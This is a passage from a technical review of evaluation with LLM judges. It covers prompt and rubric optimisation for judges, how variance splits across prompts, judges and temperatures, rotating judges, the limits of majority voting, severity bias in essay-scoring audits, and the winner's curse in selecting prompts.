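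*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) used GEPA to optimise the prompts of a judge for a customer-support system, and measured agreement between different judge models with Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance). Kappa between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini rose from 0.00 to 0.745. It started at zero because the mini model had put every item in the same class. Kappa between GPT-5 and o3 reached 0.950 after optimisation. Clearer prompts evidently made the models apply similar rules, but the comparison doesn't show whether people would apply the same ones.

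Some developers search over examples instead, or simply add them. The Python library DSPy has several optimisers for this. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used the simplest one to build a judge's few-shot examples from 20 labelled questions. The judge's agreement with people on the other ten questions rose from 0.80 to 0.86. That optimiser doesn't compare alternative example sets, and we can't conclude much from a gain of this size on ten questions.

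*PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) compared search over examples with search over criteria. The judges, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemma 4, rated online-shopping conversations for bias, toxicity and personalisation. The starting prompt followed G-Eval. In each run, 500 conversation turns arrived one after another, and the system updated the prompt up to six times using the human scores available so far.

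One method, Rubric Synthesis, closely resembles AutoCalibrate. GPT-5.4 writes twelve new versions of the criteria, six from scratch and six by revising the current version. The system tests them alongside the current prompt and keeps the best of the thirteen. Another method searches for a good example set by modelling what separates successful sets from the others. A third, SIMBA, adds either a rule or an example at each step.

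In one experiment, the mix of human scores changed abruptly after turn 214. The table shows how much each method reduced the judge's average error compared with keeping the starting prompt unchanged. These are medians over three runs in which low scores came first.

| Judge and method | Just before the change | Just after | End of the run | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano, Rubric Synthesis (medium) | 58% | −12% | 25% | 28% |
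| GPT-5.4 nano, example search (small) | 11% | 5% | 11% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, GEPA then example search | 51% | 21% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemma 4, Rubric Synthesis (large) | 59% | −11% | 39% | 30% |
| Gemma 4, example search (large) | 40% | 40% | 32% | 39% |
| Gemma 4, SIMBA (medium) | 59% | 31% | 51% | 44% |

Choosing the best of thirteen sets of criteria worked very well until the data changed. It then did worse than the original prompt until later updates fixed the problem. Kleinkop and colleagues think the criteria had become too specialised, though they did not test this explanation directly. Example search gave smaller gains before the change but lost less afterwards. The search helped Gemma far more than GPT-5.4 nano, but Gemma used the larger version of it, so the difference may not be due to the judge model.

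No method was best for both judges. In an earlier comparison of 23 configurations, only the small and medium versions of Rubric Synthesis offered a good trade-off between error and cost for both. Some of the most expensive searches did no better than cheaper ones. Because each configuration was run three times, Kleinkop and colleagues treat that comparison as a first screening, not a ranking.

### Keeping several candidates

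Selection discards all but the best candidate, even when the others capture something useful. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps several and weights them. It uses a task description and fewer than 100 pieces of human feedback to generate ten single criteria, five full rubrics, one judge with selected examples and one with an optimised prompt. It adds existing measures from a bank of 48, filters the pool, and fits a regression that predicts the human scores from the candidates' scores.

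A weighted combination of different sets of criteria is another form of averaging. If the sets make different mistakes, combining them can cancel some of those mistakes, which repeating a single prompt cannot do. With Qwen3 32B as the judge, AutoMetrics had the highest Kendall correlation with human scores on all five tasks. On product descriptions it reached 0.382, compared with 0.272 for an ordinary judge. With GPT-4o mini it failed on travel plans, where its correlation was −0.034, compared with 0.199 for the ordinary judge. That dataset has only 72 items, and the margins of error were 0.17 and 0.13. With so little data, the weights can fit chance patterns, just as picking the best of many candidates can.

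### Rerunning the search

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, ran the experiment that the AutoCalibrate preprint lacks: they repeated the entire search. Their optimiser, SPEAR, is an agent that writes code to analyse a judge's errors, rewrites the prompt, and goes back to the best earlier version if the new one does worse. They ran it seven times on each of three tasks from a recruiting assistant at LinkedIn, and did the same with GEPA and another optimiser, TextGrad. The judge was GPT-4o at temperature zero. These are the average kappas with human labels, with standard errors in brackets:

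| What the judge checks | SPEAR | GEPA | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job location | 0.483 (0.044) | 0.260 (0.033) | 0.159 (0.019) |
| Employment type | 0.562 (0.067) | 0.461 (0.042) | −0.047 (0.035) |
| Unsound inferences | 0.900 (0.013) | 0.873 (0.016) | 0.640 (0.009) |

TextGrad used a weaker model to write its revisions, so its results are not directly comparable with the other two.

Multiplying a standard error over seven runs by $\sqrt{7}$ gives the standard deviation of a single run, which for SPEAR is about 0.12 on job location, 0.18 on employment type and 0.03 on unsound inferences. Two people running the same search on the same labelled data could therefore get very different judges. One run on job location finished at 0.76, slightly above the 0.74 agreement between people, and another finished at 0.25, so anyone who saw only one of them would badly misjudge the method.

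These kappas come from the same 130 or so items that SPEAR used to choose its prompts. The kappa for its employment type prompt fell from 0.82 on one half of those items to 0.38 on the other. Lu and colleagues had at first searched harder with some methods than with others, so to make the comparison fair, they reported the average of each method's seven runs instead of its best run.

Error analysis mattered a great deal on the harder tasks. Without its code tool, SPEAR's kappa on job location was 0.35 lower, though that comparison used a single run. In one successful run, the agent grouped the judge's mistakes and found that many involved phrases such as "within commutable distance". It then checked whether the recruiter had named a base city and added a rule about invalid commuting constraints. A random draw of ten examples might contain one such case or none, so a model drafting criteria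 from those ten would have little reason to write that rule.

Even the measurement of a single prompt can be noisy enough to mislead a search. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers and a Claude Opus 4.6 agent revised a judge's prompt about 50 times, and kappa with human reviewers rose from 0.37 to 0.55. But kappa for the same prompt could change by about 0.13 from one run to the next, so a search that kept every revision with a higher kappa would often have kept revisions that didn't improve the judge. The researchers tested one change at a time and ignored small differences in kappa. They also read the judge's reasoning and rejected edits that produced the right score for the wrong reason.

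## The case for varying every setting and reporting the spread

Repeated runs of the SPEAR search produced judges of very different quality from the same labelled data. Some researchers conclude from such results that nobody should rely on a single winning configuration. Any one prompt, example set, temperature or judge model is one of many defensible choices, and another choice would have given different scores. On this view, to report results honestly, researchers should average over several choices and state how much uncertainty remains.

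The approach is older than language models. Generalizability theory, which psychologists set out in a 1972 book, divides the variance in test scores among sources such as the test-takers, the questions and the raters. Messing applies it to LLM judges and benchmarks under the name "total evaluation error".

### How the choice of settings can reverse a finding

Social scientists increasingly use LLMs to label texts and then test hypotheses on the labels. Suppose researchers want to know which of two parties posts more hostile messages, and one prompt leads the model to count sarcasm as hostility. If one party is more sarcastic, that prompt could reverse the result.

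*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured this risk across 37 labelling tasks. According to Messing, 31% of the hypotheses tested with state-of-the-art models led to incorrect conclusions when the model and prompt varied. Someone who chose the configuration to get a particular result could reverse the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects. The second figure is a worst case because it assumes deliberate cheating, but an honest researcher who tries several prompts and keeps the one with the clearest result runs a milder version of the same risk.

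Reporting only the best of many noisy scores can also inflate leaderboard results. Before the launch of Llama 4, Chatbot Arena tested 27 private variants of the model, and only the top score became public. Using a sample of 4,676 Arena matches, Messing estimated how much noise alone would add to the best of 27 scores. The estimated gain was 56 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, with one judge and one prompt, and 32 points with an average over three judges and five prompts.

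### Why an interval that counts only items is too narrow

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of repetitions of a study. The share that actually do is the interval's coverage. For an average score over $N$ items, the usual interval is

$$\bar{Y} \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the item scores. This allows for the luck of drawing these items and not others, but it takes the prompt, judge and temperature as given.

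Messing instead writes each score as a sum of effects:

$$Y = \mu + \underbrace{a_i}_{\text{item}} + \underbrace{p_v}_{\text{prompt}} + \underbrace{t_h}_{\text{temperature}} + \underbrace{j_m}_{\text{judge}} + \text{interactions} + \text{noise}.$$

An interaction is a joint effect, such as a judge that is harsh only on certain items. A mixed-effects model combines fixed and random effects. Suppose three prompts give average scores of 6.8, 7.1 and 7.4. A model with fixed effects estimates those three averages but doesn't estimate how a fourth prompt would score. A model with random effects treats the three prompts as draws from a larger population and estimates how much average scores vary across it, here with a standard deviation of 0.3. The choice of prompts alone then gives the average of the three a standard error of $0.3/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.17.

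Messing treats items and prompts as random but treats judges and temperatures as fixed, because people usually choose judges and temperatures deliberately. The interval still includes a term for the differences between judges, so it is too wide for a user who cares only about one particular panel, with coverage of 99–100% in simulations.

With one prompt, one judge and one temperature, the average over $N$ items settles at $\mu + p_v + t_h + j_m$. Adding items narrows the interval around that value, and $\mu$ drops out of it. Messing simulated this 1,000 times for each design:

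| Settings in the design and the model | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| One prompt, one judge, one temperature | 45% with 20 items, 5% with 2,000 |
| Three prompts | about 52% |
| Three prompts and three judges | about 84% |
| Three prompts, three judges and three temperatures | about 95% |

The drop in the first row follows from the sizes of the effects in the simulation. Together, the prompt, judge and temperature shift the average by about 0.23 (one standard deviation). The interval extends about 0.15 either side of the average with 20 items but only 0.015 with 2,000, so the interval for 2,000 items seldom includes the true value.

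These percentages illustrate the mechanism and don't estimate the coverage of a typical benchmark. Messing made the three effects equally large so that each would be clear. The simulation also included only three judges and three temperatures, so the last design used all of them and had no error from choosing among them. With real judges on Chatbot Arena matches, coverage fell less, from a reasonable level at 100 matches to 78% at 2,000. The "true value" in that test was the average over all three judges and five prompts, so the test measured agreement with the panel, not with people.

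### Which settings matter in real evaluations

The largest source of variance differs between evaluations. Messing had three judges assess 141 answers to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. About 94% of the answers were plainly safe, and the judges disagreed mostly about the rest. Differences between the judges' averages made up 43.8% of the variance in the overall score, and disagreements about particular items made up another 16.7%. Prompt wording by itself accounted for less than 0.5%, though its interaction with the judge added 12.4%. Repeating identical calls made almost no difference, because the noise had already averaged out over the items.

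Using three prompts and three judges, with no repeats, cut the standard error by 49% and took nine times as many judge calls as using one prompt and one judge. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats took 120 times as many calls as that same baseline and cut the standard error by only about another 5%.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam scored with an answer key instead of a judge, differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, and differences between prompts made up 2.7%. A design that asked every question three times had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of one that used its calls on new questions first, then on new prompts once the questions ran out.

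Publishing at least five reruns, as Ayyagari advises, shows sampling noise but not the variation from these other sources. The published intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents on command-line tasks, are based only on reruns of the same 89 tasks. Those intervals do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agent, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

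*MÖVE* reports intervals for its 39 models by resampling the test items. On question answering, the top model was indistinguishable from 15 others, so the paper recommends reading such rankings as tiers. These intervals don't account for the choice of judge, so the real tiers may be wider.

### Why more questions can't make up for too few judges

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, give a formula for the effect of choosing only some of the available judges. Suppose a model answers each of $n$ questions $m$ times, and $K$ judges drawn from a pool of $P$ score every answer. The variance of the overall average is

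$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{X}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(s_Q^2 + \frac{s_A^2}{m} + \frac{s_R^2}{mK}\right) + \frac{s_J^2}{K}\cdot\frac{P-K}{P-1}.$$

The variance $s_Q^2$ comes from the choice of questions, since a model does better on some than on others. The variance $s_A^2$ comes from differences between the model's answers when it answers the same question again. The residual, $s_R^2$, covers the judges' random noise and their disagreements about particular answers. The variance $s_J^2$ comes from the judges' constant leniency or harshness. Its term contains neither $n$ nor $m$, so adding questions or answers doesn't change it. The term falls as $K$ rises and reaches zero when the user includes the whole pool.

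Five judges scored ten sets of answers to the 80 questions of MT-Bench. For Qwen 2.5 7B's answers, the variances were 1.530 for questions, 0.266 for answers, 1.486 for the residual and 0.947 for judges. With one randomly chosen judge and one answer per question, the standard deviation of the average score is 0.99 points. With 8,000 questions instead of 80, it would be 0.97.

A single judge's leniency can distort comparisons because it doesn't apply equally to every model. When Qwen was the judge, it gave its own answers 8.02 and GPT-5.2's 7.91, a gap within the margin of error. GPT-5.2 gave its own answers 8.67 and Qwen's 6.10.

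Zhu and colleagues recommend rotating the judges, so that the first judge scores the first question, the second judge the second, and so on around the pool. Each judge then scores an equal share, and the harsh ones offset the lenient ones. Their measured variances give these results for one answer to each of the 80 questions:

| Assignment of judges | Judge calls | Standard deviation of the average |
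|---|---|---|
| One random judge for all questions | 80 | 0.99 |
| A new random judge for each question | 80 | 0.23 |
| Five judges in rotation | 80 | 0.20 |
| All five judges on every question | 400 | 0.16 |

Most of the gain comes from using different judges for different questions. Strict rotation adds a little more and requires no more calls than using one judge. Zhu and colleagues report that, at five calls per question, rotation reduces variance by about 30–35% compared with random assignment, but that figure leaves out the variance from the choice of questions. For Qwen, the reduction is only about 9% when that variance is included.

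Rotation suits averages over many questions. It would be unfair to individual students, because one student's essay might go to the harshest judge and another's to the most lenient. Judges also differ in more than overall harshness. In *MÖVE*, three judges agreed about as poorly on the ranking of outputs as on the scores, which wouldn't happen if they differed only in harshness. The formula also defines the right score as the average of the pool, so if every judge is too generous, rotating them doesn't remove the error.

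### One budget spent four ways

The same reasoning applies to example sets. Suppose a user has 1,000 judge calls to estimate a chatbot's average score. Let the variance between questions be 1.5, close to the value for Qwen. For the examples and the sampling noise, take the standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.7 from the earlier illustration of the two-source formula. If the example set shifts all scores equally, then with $n$ questions, $d$ example sets and 1,000 calls the variance of the average is

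$$\frac{1.5}{n} + \frac{0.25}{d} + \frac{0.49}{1000}.$$

The last column shows the standard error that the user would calculate from the spread between questions alone.

| Use of the 1,000 calls | Actual standard deviation | Standard error from questions alone |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats: 100 questions, one example set, ten calls each | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| Items: 1,000 questions, one example set, one call each | 0.50 | 0.04 |
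| Example sets: 100 questions, each scored once with the same ten sets | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Both: 1,000 questions, each with its own random example set | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Repeats and extra questions barely help, because neither reduces the 0.25 that comes from using a single example set. Extra questions also make the reported error most misleading, at less than a tenth of the true error. Drawing new examples for every question solves both problems. Variation between example sets then becomes part of the variation between questions, so even the ordinary interval includes it.

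Whether to spend calls on more example sets depends on how much scores vary between sets. If the standard deviation between sets were 0.1 instead of 0.5, using the same budget for 1,000 questions with one set would give 0.11, slightly better than the 0.13 from 100 questions with ten sets. A fresh set for every question would still do best, but it requires a large pool of scored examples and loses the discount that providers offer on repeated text.

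Anyone comparing two chatbots with changing examples should use the same examples for both answers to a question, so that shared shifts cancel.

### Pilot studies

Because these variances differ between tasks, Messing recommends measuring them in a pilot. The smallest pilot has 30 items, three prompts and five repeats at one temperature with one judge, which takes 450 calls. The user fits the mixed-effects model, puts the estimated variances into a formula like those above, and calculates which extra calls would reduce the error most. Since the choice of judge was often the largest source of variance, Messing also advises including a broad set of plausible judges and checking them against human labels where available.

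A pilot this small gives only a rough estimate of how much the prompt affects scores. For normally distributed effects, a variance estimated from three prompts has a standard error about as large as the variance. In Messing's simulations, the pilot reliably identified the best use of extra calls when one source of variation was clearly the largest. It did little better than chance when adding prompts and adding repeats were about equally useful, but in that case the wrong choice makes little difference.

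The results also don't transfer well between judge models. Messing used a simulated pilot on a noisy, cheap model to predict the error of a more stable one. The prediction was off by more than 100%, though the pilot still usually identified the right improvement.

### Ten scoring runs per judge

A simpler protocol varies only the judge and the sampling. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of it at the payments company Visa. Five models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, explained what makes some kinds of merchant, from grocery stores to casinos, riskier than others. The same models then scored all the explanations from 0 to 10 on five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness. The protocol calls for ten scoring runs per judge at a temperature of 0.7, and reports the mean and standard deviation. For example, GPT-5.1 gave Claude's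 explanations a score of 9.02 ± 0.12.

It isn't clear that these were ten separate calls. The paper's algorithm describes a loop of ten evaluations, but its published prompt instructs the judge to perform all ten runs itself and calculate the statistics. In a single conversation, the judge can see its earlier scores, so the runs aren't independent, and it may make up a plausible spread. Some of the arithmetic is also wrong. The total is supposed to be the mean of the five criteria, but GPT-5.1's scores for Claude average 9.22, not the reported 9.02. Making ten separate calls and calculating the mean and standard deviation in ordinary software would avoid these problems.

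Even taken at face value, the ± figure is a poor guide to how far to trust a score. When the judges knew which model had written each explanation, the standard deviations across runs ranged from 0.10 to 0.29. But the judges' average scores for Perplexity Sonar's explanations ranged from 7.96 to 8.76, and 26 payments experts gave them 7.73. Across all the explanations, the judges scored an average of 0.46 points higher than the experts. The five judges share this tendency, so averaging their scores would not remove it.

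### Bad prompts in the average

If human labels are available, there seems little reason to include a bad prompt in the average. Suppose four prompts give the right average score and a fifth scores everything two points too low. Averaging all five makes the result 0.4 points too low and uses a fifth of the calls on the faulty prompt. A few dozen human scores would be enough to identify it. Wen and colleagues' search showed that ordinary prompts can also differ considerably in how well their scores match people's.

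In Messing's MMLU experiment, for example, a fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies ran on until the length limit cut them off. Messing excluded that prompt, but counting the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%. A user who took that figure literally would have spent the budget on more prompts instead of fixing the broken one.

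The method rules out such cases by assuming that the prompts are interchangeable, meaning they set the same task in the same answer format and none is systematically better. A format check catches a prompt like the fifth one without human labels, but it won't catch a prompt that produces correctly formatted scores that are less accurate.

Averaging can still improve accuracy when the weaker prompts are left in. On the Chatbot Arena matches, averaging over three judges and five prompts raised agreement with human votes from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges scored answers separately, and from 68.3% to 69.6% when they compared answers directly. But Messing compared the average with a single judge, so these results don't show that averaging would beat a judge and prompt chosen using human labels.

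A user can combine the two approaches by rejecting prompts whose scores clearly disagree with people's and averaging over the rest. It is hard to decide where to set the cut-off because small differences in agreement are often noise, as *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* found. Setting it before seeing the results keeps the user from rejecting prompts just because their conclusions are inconvenient.

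## Whether a steadier score is a more accurate one

In Lail and Markham's test, averaging eight judgments instead of using one raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by almost ten points. But in *LLM Judges as Raters*, an audit of essay marking, Sunkavalli (2026) concludes that averaging makes a judge's score more stable without making it more accurate, because "replication sharpens a biased number".

The two papers agree that averaging is, in Lail and Markham's words, "noise control, not new judgment". They differ on how much of a judge's error is noise, which depends on the judge's task.

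### Majority votes of five

The simplest case is a verdict that is either right or wrong. Suppose a judge has a chance $p$ of being right about an item on each call, and the calls are independent. A majority of five is right if at least three of the calls are:

$$P_5 = p^5 + 5p^4(1-p) + 10p^3(1-p)^2.$$

Voting makes the judge's more frequent verdict on each item more likely, so it makes errors as well as correct verdicts more consistent. The chance of a correct verdict rises from 80% to 94% for items that start at 80%, and from 55% to 59% for items that start at 55%, but it falls from 40% to 32% for items that start at 40%. The last column of this table covers a collection in which half the items start at 80% and half at 40%.

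| Votes | Item at 80% | Item at 55% | Item at 40% | Mixed collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 55% | 40% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 90% | 57% | 35% | 62.4% |
| 5 | 94% | 59% | 32% | 63.0% |
| 11 | 99% | 63% | 25% | 61.7% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |

Accuracy on the mixed collection peaks at five votes and then declines, because accuracy on the easy items can rise little further while accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) shows when a mixture of easy and hard questions produces this rise and fall.

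A gain in average accuracy can hide losses on individual problems. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on answering 198 hard science problems, not on judging answers. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for one model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the other, but it lowered accuracy on 56.6% and 65.7% of the problems, respectively. The averages rose because a few large gains outweighed many losses.

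The chance $p$ can differ from item to item, so a judge's overall accuracy doesn't determine how much voting will change it. If a judge is right 70% of the time on every item, taking five votes raises its accuracy to 84%. If it is always right on 70% of the items and always wrong on the rest, its accuracy stays at 70% however many times it votes.

Real judges can be close to the second case. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled repeated verdicts at a temperature of 0.7 and measured how strongly a judge's errors on the same item were correlated, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always the same). On LLMBar, a set of 419 comparisons designed to mislead judges, the correlation was 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 judge's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.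 If every item had the same 46.3% chance of a correct verdict, five votes would have lowered its accuracy to 43%.

Yi Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, shows that two calls per item on a labelled set are often enough to tell whether voting is likely to help. Three votes are certain to beat one if the judge is right more than half the time and items with exactly one correct call are more than twice as common as items with two wrong calls. For example, if both calls are right on 60% of items, one is right on 28% and neither is right on 12%, single-call accuracy is 74%, and three votes would raise it to between 75.1% and 82.7%. A small labelled set adds sampling error to both limits.

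Without labels, repeated calls show only which verdict the judge usually gives. Yagubyan calculated that the majority verdict from 11 trials matches the judge's own 50-trial verdict 95% of the time on average. This helps estimate how many calls are needed to find the judge's usual verdict, which may still be wrong.

### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

Sunkavalli audited LLM judges as if they were human examiners, who can be consistent and still mark too harshly. The audit used 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian national exam, and 1,400 English essays from a 2012 scoring competition. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored each essay three times at a temperature of 0.7, but one model's English scores are missing because its provider withdrew access. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses before collecting the data.

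The ENEM scale runs from 0 to 1,000. The variance in the Portuguese scores divided up like this:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays | 56.7% |
| Judge severity | 16.7% |
| Judge-by-essay disagreement | 14.3% |
| Repeated scoring by the same judge | 7.8% |
| Essay topics | 3.5% |
| Judge-by-topic disagreement | 1.0% |

Severity is a judge's tendency to score everything high or low. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below, a gap of 219 points. The remaining disagreement, called judge-by-essay disagreement, occurs when one judge prefers an essay that another marks down. Repeating the calls to one judge can reduce only the 7.8%.

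When each score was the mean of three calls, the judges' typical (root-mean-square) error against the human scores was 191 points. The audit's variances imply that the error would be about 194 points with one call and 189 with an unlimited number. Setting the temperature to zero wouldn't have helped either. In a smaller test with 11 of the judges, it removed 38% to 100% of the variation between repeats, depending on the judge, but changed no judge's average score by more than nine points.

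Correcting the judges with ten human-scored essays reduced the error about ten times as much as unlimited repetition could have. Sunkavalli measured each judge's average gap from the human scores on a small set of essays and subtracted it from that judge's scores on 400 others. With sets of 10, 30 and 100 essays, the error fell from 191 points to 167, 162 and 160.

Most of the error remained, because subtracting a constant cannot correct disagreements about particular essays. Some of it may come from the human scores, which were taken from online marking platforms with only one score per essay. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays. Calibration on 100 essays cut wrongful fails to 10% but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the results were still wrong.

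Calibration also stops being valid when the judge changes. Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, so if a school switched from 4.5 to 4.6 without recalibrating, its students' scores would drop even if their writing hadn't changed.

The English essays had two trained human raters, which allowed a fairer test. Sunkavalli compared the best judge's error on each set of essays with the typical gap between the two raters, in points on that set's own scale:

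| English essay set | Best judge | Second human rater |
|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Set 2 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Set 7 | 3.54 | 1.88 |
| Set 8 | 2.63 | 2.74 |

Sunkavalli compared the best of 11 judges on each of four sets with a second trained human. The best judge beat the human on only one set, even though picking the best of 11 each time favored the judges. These judges gave their scores without reasoning first, so judges that reason might do better.

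### Consistent judges that disagree with people

Other audits found the same gap between consistency and accuracy. *Reliability without Validity*, cited earlier for its summary of repeat tests, also reports its own, much larger experiment, with 21 judges from nine providers, three benchmarks, 118 runs and about 541,000 judgments, all at temperature zero. It measured each judge's agreement with itself across three to five runs, where 1 is perfect agreement. It also presented each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the win rate of the answer shown first was from one half.

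Qwen 3 8B had the highest self-agreement on MT-Bench, at 0.992, but also the strongest position bias, at 0.192, which means it favoured one position in about 69% of its verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Flash had self-agreement of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 harder comparisons with objectively correct answers, Qwen's kappa with the correct answers was 0.289, compared with 0.875 for the best judge, Claude Opus 4.6.

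But a consistent judge could also be a good one. Gemini 3.1 Pro had self-agreement of 0.977 on MT-Bench, a position bias of only 0.038 and the highest kappa with human verdicts (0.511). A user could not have determined which of these judges to trust from self-agreement alone.

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) tested two small judges that run on a user's own computer. Nine people scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, and each judge scored every answer three times with the same rubric.

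| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with human scores | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average error, in points | 27.71 | 18.64 |
| Average excess over human scores | 23.04 | 9.54 |

The people's scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, so disagreement among them can't explain these errors. Llama was more consistent than the other judge but less accurate. The standard deviation of its three scores for an answer averaged 0.28 points, a hundredth of its average error, so averaging the scores could barely reduce that error. Both judges' low correlations with the people's scores mean that they also ranked the answers badly.

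The test is narrow. All the answers came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and both judges are old and small, so their correlations are weak evidence about a current frontier model.

### Errors in a ranking and errors in a score

Generalizability theory has separate formulas for these two kinds of error, which Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, sets out for LLM judges. Suppose $m$ judges score each text $k$ times. Let $s_J^2$ be the variance in severity, $s_{JE}^2$ the variance from disagreements about particular texts, and $s_S^2$ the sampling noise. With a single prompt, the error variances are

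$$\text{ranking: } \frac{s_{JE}^2}{m}+\frac{s_S^2}{mk}, \qquad \text{score: } \frac{s_J^2}{m}+\frac{s_{JE}^2}{m}+\frac{s_S^2}{mk}.$$

Severity drops out of the ranking, like any shift that all texts share. Sunkavalli's variances for the Portuguese essays are 4,048 for severity, 3,716 for disagreements about essays and topics, and 1,877 for noise. Putting them into the formulas gives these standard deviations, in points:

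| Design | Ranking error | Score error |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, one call | 75 | 98 |
| One judge, three calls | 66 | 92 |
| One judge, unlimited calls | 61 | 88 |
| Three judges, one call each | 43 | 57 |

Calling three different judges reduces both errors much more than calling one judge any number of times. But neither formula includes an error that all the judges share, and Sunkavalli's 12 judges averaged 88 points below the human scores.

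Kishore gives an example with simulated ratings that rewarded longer texts. The combined scores from three models and four prompts had a correlation of 0.88 with the simulated human scores and almost the same mean, so the usual checks did not reveal the length bias. It appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between the two sets of scores with the length of each text.

These formulas explain much of the disagreement over averaging. In Lail and Markham's test, the same judge scored all four answers to a question, so its severity cancelled out when the answers were compared, and much of the gain may have come from breaking ties. Sunkavalli measured the distance from a human score, where severity does not cancel out. The ENEM total also adds up five sub-scores and can take 26 values, which leaves less room for gains from breaking ties.

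Repetition does not always improve rankings much, however. On the Portuguese essays, the judges' scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56. Given the amount of noise, a correlation of 0.52 with three calls would be about 0.50 with one and 0.53 with an unlimited number. Repetition helps most when texts are so close that noise or rounding decides their order. These essays varied widely in quality, and most of the ranking error came from the judges consistently disagreeing with the human scorers about which were better.

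Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, measured where the gains in ranking stop. They had two open models write 128 solutions to each of a range of maths, coding and puzzle problems, and then score their own solutions. For a pair with one correct and one incorrect solution, let $p$ be the chance that the incorrect one scores at least as high. The researchers split this chance into two parts:

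$$p = p^2 + p(1-p).$$

The first part is the squared bias and the second is the variance. A pair that the judge gets wrong 40% of the time contributes 0.16 of squared bias and 0.24 of variance. A pair that it gets wrong every time contributes 1 of squared bias and no variance, so more calls can't reduce its error.

They ran each scoring method 20 times at each level of spending. Variance generally kept falling as the number of calls rose, while bias fell at first and then levelled off. They estimate that with enough calls, bias would make up 91% to 99% of the remaining ranking error. Even with their best method, which scores solutions in random groups of four, the chosen solution was right 14.3 percentage points less often than with perfect selection. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, levelled off about nine points short of perfect selection on a test of command-line tasks.

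All these models judged their own work, which may make their bias worse. In a preliminary test, using other models as judges reduced the bias. AutoCalibrate's gains from single calls suggest that new scoring criteria may reduce it too.

### An experiment to separate noise from bias

None of these studies varied the number of calls and measured both kinds of error on the same texts. The English essays would suit such an experiment because two trained raters scored each one. A judge would score every essay 20 times. Researchers would then use 1, 3, 8 and 20 of those scores to calculate how far the judge is from the human scores and what share of essay pairs it puts in the same order as both raters. They would report close pairs separately, break ties at random, and repeat the calculation after calibrating the judge on 30 other essays.

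If noise is the main problem in ranking and bias the main problem in scoring, extra calls should improve the order of close pairs but hardly change how far the scores are from the human ones. Calibration should bring the scores closer to the human ones without changing their order. If extra calls also bring the scores much closer, this explanation is wrong.

Breaking ties at random would show how much of Lail and Markham's gain could come from their scoring rule. If one call with random tie-breaking orders close pairs almost as well as eight calls do, the rule accounts for most of the gain. Pairs still in the wrong order after 20 calls suggest bias. The researchers could rescore those pairs with different criteria or another judge to see which change corrects the order.

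Sunkavalli has published all the scores, so anyone can try a version with three repeats without making new calls. Twenty repeats of all 1,400 English essays would take 28,000 calls per judge, or roughly $120 at the audit's average price of about $460 for 110,571 calls.

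## Whether the best of many random draws stays best on new data

A search such as AutoCalibrate's scores every candidate on one labelled set and keeps the one that agrees most with human scores. That candidate may be better than the others, or it may just happen to suit the texts in that set. Suppose 60 drafts of the scoring criteria would each have a correlation of 0.50 with human scores over an unlimited number of texts. On a limited set, their measured correlations would differ by chance. If the standard deviation is 0.04, the highest correlation will average about 0.59, but the draft that achieved it should still be expected to score about 0.50 on new texts.

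Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the bias comes from using the same labels to choose a prompt and to report how well it performs. It can therefore arise even though choosing a prompt doesn't train the model, which means the model can't memorise the labels.

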